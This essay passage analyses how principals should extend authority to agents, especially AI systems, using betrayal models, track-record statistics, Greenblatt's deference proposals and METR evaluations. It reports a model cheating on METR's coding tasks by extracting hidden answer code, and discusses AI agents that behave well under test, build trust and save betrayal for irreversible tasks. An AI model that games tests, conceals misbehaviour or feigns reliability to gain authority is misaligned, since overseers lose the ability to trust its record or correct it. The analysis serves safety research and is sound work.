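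Nine in ten reliable agents never get the major task, even though their records are perfect. If a betrayal on the major task were worth 100 instead of 10, the principal could promote only one in a hundred. A clean record at the lower level therefore does less to justify a large increase in authority than a small one.

### Starting small

Extending authority in smaller steps reduces the temptation to overstate readiness. The economist Joel Watson studied this approach in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999). Two partners each suspect that the other may prefer to betray them, so they start with low stakes and raise them as long as both cooperate. An early betrayal does little harm and ends the partnership before the stakes are high.

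Suppose that, for each unit of authority given to the same 100 agents, each of the 72 reliable agents gains the principal 1 and a betrayal by any of the 28 opposed agents loses it 9. If the principal gives every agent ten units at once, it gains 720 from the reliable agents and loses 2,520 to the opposed ones, a net loss of 1,800. If it first gives each agent one unit and all 28 opposed agents betray it immediately, it loses 180 overall in that round. It then gains 720 by giving ten units to each of the 72 who remain, for a net gain of 540 over both rounds.

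This depends on opposed agents revealing themselves early. Suppose an agent has one unit of authority and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per period. If it expects ten units in the next period, it will wait, because betraying then is worth 9 to it today, compared with 1 for betraying now. If authority rises by only 10% a period, betraying one period later is worth 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the agent does slightly better by betraying at once. At that pace, authority takes 25 periods to rise from one unit to ten.

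A slow schedule can't expose an agent that doesn't discount the future, because the agent will wait as long as its authority keeps rising. People usually have some reason to hurry. An AI system's patience is harder to estimate, so a principal can't calculate a safe pace for one this way.

The prospect of promotion gives a merely self-interested agent more to lose. If trust is worth 1 next period and will grow by 5% in every period after that, it is worth about 16 today, compared with 9 if it didn't grow. A lie that gains the agent 12 then isn't worth telling. Once authority stops growing, a lie that gains 12 times the value of trust per period becomes worth telling, so the principal shouldn't relax after the final promotion.

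### What a clean record proves

A principal who isn't worried about deliberate betrayal can treat an agent's record as a sample. An agent that succeeds with probability s on each independent trial succeeds on all n trials with probability sⁿ. An agent with a 90% success rate therefore completes 29 trials without a failure only 4.7% of the time, and a weaker agent does so less often. A run of 29 successes thus supports a success rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence.

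| Success rate to support at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as many trials. A unit that holds one exercise a week would need nearly six years to complete 299 trials. An AI agent can run many trials in parallel, which makes long records practical for tasks that software can score.

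The standard rejects many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 95%, above the 90% threshold, completes 29 trials without a failure only 23% of the time. The probability that a particular agent is good enough also depends on how common good agents are, so it isn't the same as the 95% confidence level. If 5 of 100 agents succeed 99% of the time and the other 95 succeed 90% of the time, fewer than half of those with 29 straight successes will be from the better group.

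The trials also have to be independent. If an agent misunderstands how a payments system handles refunds, 299 tests that never involve a refund won't reveal it. Repeating the same test 299 times also adds little. A clean record means only that nobody noticed a failure. If users notice one failure in three, 299 tasks without a complaint support a success rate of about 97%, not 99%.

A long record can also mislead when the next task is different. Suppose an agent has succeeded at 99% of its familiar work, but 10% of its new job is of a kind it has never tried. If it fails every task of that kind, its overall success rate drops to about 89%. The old trials can't bound the failure rate on the new tasks because they didn't include any. A new version of an AI model raises the same problem, since Feng and colleagues found that retraining could greatly change how often a model admitted its failures.

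If an agent can recognise tests and behaves well whenever it does, a clean test record is equally likely whether or not it would behave well elsewhere. The record is therefore no evidence of how it would behave in real use (the likelihood ratio is 1), and more tests of the same kind don't help. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, raised this as its main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests, which look for harmful aims or behaviour.

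Records from real use avoid some of this difficulty. METR also said that weeks of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without a major incident had raised its confidence. But ordinary users may never give a model the opportunities that matter most, and in Sobel's theory an opposed agent would also behave well without such an opportunity.

If the agent chooses its own tasks, its record can overstate how well it would do on all of them. Suppose half the available jobs are easy ones that an agent always completes, and half are hard ones that it completes 60% of the time. An agent that accepts only easy jobs can build a perfect record of 299, but it will succeed only 80% of the time if the principal then assigns it everything. The record is still good evidence that the agent is reliable when it says it is ready, provided it can keep declining jobs. To learn about the agent's ability across all jobs,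 the principal has to assign some at random.

### Deferring on work that people can't check

All these calculations assume that someone can tell a success from a failure. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt considers what to do when people can't. He uses "defer" to mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors, managing the risks and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, people would have no safeguards that could work if the systems turned out to be seeking power for themselves.

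Greenblatt's rough target is a system with the ability and judgement of the best human experts in AI safety. It would also have to accept correction and shutdown, and pursue its users' interests on questions without clear answers. These qualities would have to last through projects equivalent to a decade or more of human work, done by thousands of copies at once. He admits that nobody really knows what level would be enough.

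Greenblatt proposes several tests. Developers could give a system an unsolved problem from a field that people understand better, such as string theory, and see whether it makes sensible progress unaided. If they controlled its training data, they could check whether it rediscovers results it has never read. Unpublished research from some safety organisations could serve the same purpose. Developers could also give the system smaller pieces of real safety work, test its judgement with narrow exams, and put it in situations where misbehaving would be easy.

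Forecasting is another possibility, because a good forecast about a complicated matter takes some of the same judgement as a strategic decision, but people can eventually check it. This works best if the system wasn't trained directly on forecasting, because otherwise it may have learned a skill that doesn't carry over to anything else.

Extending authority in steps helps only if good behaviour on checkable work carries over to work that nobody can check. Greenblatt suggests measuring this by limiting the supervision in training. For example, developers could train one model with reviewers who spend an hour on each answer and another with reviewers who spend a week, then have experts examine both models' work at length. If the first model does much worse, its training has taught it to satisfy hurried reviewers. A model trained under the best available supervision may then have a similar fault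 on tasks too hard for any reviewer.

The length of the real project is less of an obstacle. A system that works 50 times as fast as a person does about four years' work in a month, so a one-month trial could test it on a very large project. If the real project lasted five months, developers would have to extrapolate only by a factor of five. But people might need many months, or years, to decide whether the trial had gone well, because checking an answer to a philosophical or strategic question can be nearly as hard as producing it.

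Developers could also fool themselves by repeatedly adjusting a system until it passes its tests. Greenblatt recommends keeping some tests separate from those used to improve the system, and preferring methods that developers understand. He expects tests to help improve systems but not to give high assurance.

Even this modest conclusion depends on setting some large problems aside. He mostly assumes that developers have separately ruled out scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. He assumes the same about people tampering with the training data or hijacking the system later, and about systems that act differently because they recognise a test. These assumptions exclude Sobel's opposed agent, because without them a system that was only building trust could pass every test he describes.

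### Two assessments by METR

Even ability on checkable tasks has become hard to measure. METR often estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR does this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

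When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts.

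| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats may or may not have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability and counting it as a success can overstate it. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

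METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the published summary, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents of cheating and concealment by the model, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A principal who can't tell whether a record improved because of better behaviour or better concealment shouldn't extend authority based on the improvement alone.

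The other assessment concerned Anthropic. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. As part of this argument, it cited its clean record with earlier models as evidence about the newer ones. It also cautioned that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

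Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to training the models to behave well, and thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

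Limited ability to do harm is a good reason to keep using a model with its present authority but a poor reason to extend that authority, because the protection disappears as models improve. If a new employee can't steal much because they don't yet understand the accounts, a year without theft is little evidence of how they will behave once they do.

This protection may already have been weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But with much more access than before, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Later that month, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,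 whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Authority that the principal can take back

A principal needs less evidence to clear an agent if it can withdraw clearance after a failure. Suppose a job lasts ten periods. In each period, a reliable agent gains the principal 1 and an unreliable one loses it 9. The principal thinks there is an 80% chance the agent is reliable.

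If the principal can't withdraw clearance, it gains 10 from a reliable agent and loses 90 to an unreliable one, so granting clearance loses 10 on average. If it can withdraw clearance after one bad period, it loses only 9 to an unreliable agent. Granting clearance then gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 9 = 6.2 on average, so the option to withdraw is worth 6.2 compared with refusing.

| Periods before the principal withdraws clearance from an unreliable agent | Average gain at 80% | Lowest probability of reliability that justifies clearance |
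|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.73 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.82 |
| 10 (cannot withdraw) | −10.0 | 0.90 |

Faster detection can therefore justify clearance, just as a better agent can. The principal also has to remain able to act on what it finds. A company that dismisses the staff who used to do a job can still revoke an AI agent's access, but it has nobody to take over the work. Similarly, a principal that had already sent the mentors home could not easily have helped the Afghan police units that regressed.

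Withdrawing permission doesn't undo harm already done. A bank can cancel an agent's right to make payments, but it may not recover a payment that has already gone out. If a single failure loses 90 at once, the average in the example is −10 even if the principal withdraws clearance immediately. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

An agent working against the principal would prefer to save its betrayal for a task where the principal can't recover. Good behaviour on reversible tasks is therefore weakest as evidence about irreversible ones, where the principal needs evidence most. Before granting authority irreversibly, the principal should look for evidence that doesn't depend on past behaviour alone, or divide the authority into parts that it can take back. Full deference to AI systems, as Greenblatt describes it, is close to irreversible, because people would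 have given up their safeguards.

### The cost of moving slowly

Waiting for more evidence can also mean losing gains from a reliable agent. With G = 1 and L = 9, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time gains the principal 0.5 per task on average. Holding it back for a year of weekly tasks gives up 26, almost as much as three failures would lose. The principal doesn't know the rate is 95%, but it should count this possible loss when deciding how long a record to demand.

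A principal that never trusts an agent also never learns whether the agent is reliable. Suppose the principal first gives an agent a trial at a tenth of the usual stakes, gaining 0.1 if the agent is reliable and losing 0.9 if it is not. An agent that passes then does ten ordinary tasks, each worth 1. If unreliable agents always fail the trial, the trial is worth running even when the agent has only an 8.2% chance of being reliable. Without a trial, the principal should refuse to give the same agent a full-sized task. This argument is much weaker for agents that would pass the trial in order to betray the principal later.

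Waiting to extend authority to AI may mean extending it later to a more dangerous system. Greenblatt expects that as AI systems improve, people will find it harder to stay competitive without deferring to them. He thinks a system only slightly more capable than it needs to be is less likely to scheme than a stronger one, and easier to supervise. He therefore worries about developers who put off the handover because it sounds frightening but keep building stronger systems. He would much prefer that they slow development, which would avoid this problem.

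If nobody can gain more time, Greenblatt thinks a rushed handover is probably the best strategy available, though he says it would carry huge risks and doesn't argue the point in detail. He notes that if time is running out, deferring could still be extremely risky at the point where it becomes better than the alternatives. That point is the clearance threshold, lowered because waiting is also harmful. If the systems get a good start, he puts the chance that they would go on to manage the risks successfully at perhaps more than 90%, but this is a personal estimate with no record to test it against.

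A principal should confirm that delay would do real harm before lowering its threshold. Political timetables shaped the plans for Afghan forces, and an AI company that wants to release a product before its competitors may likewise describe a deadline it chose as one forced on it.

Authority can also usually be granted in part. Greenblatt expects people to defer to AI systems on some tasks well before they defer on everything. If the systems could be trusted with research but not strategy, for instance, people could keep making the strategic decisions for a while as the systems built a track record in research. This would slow the work somewhat.
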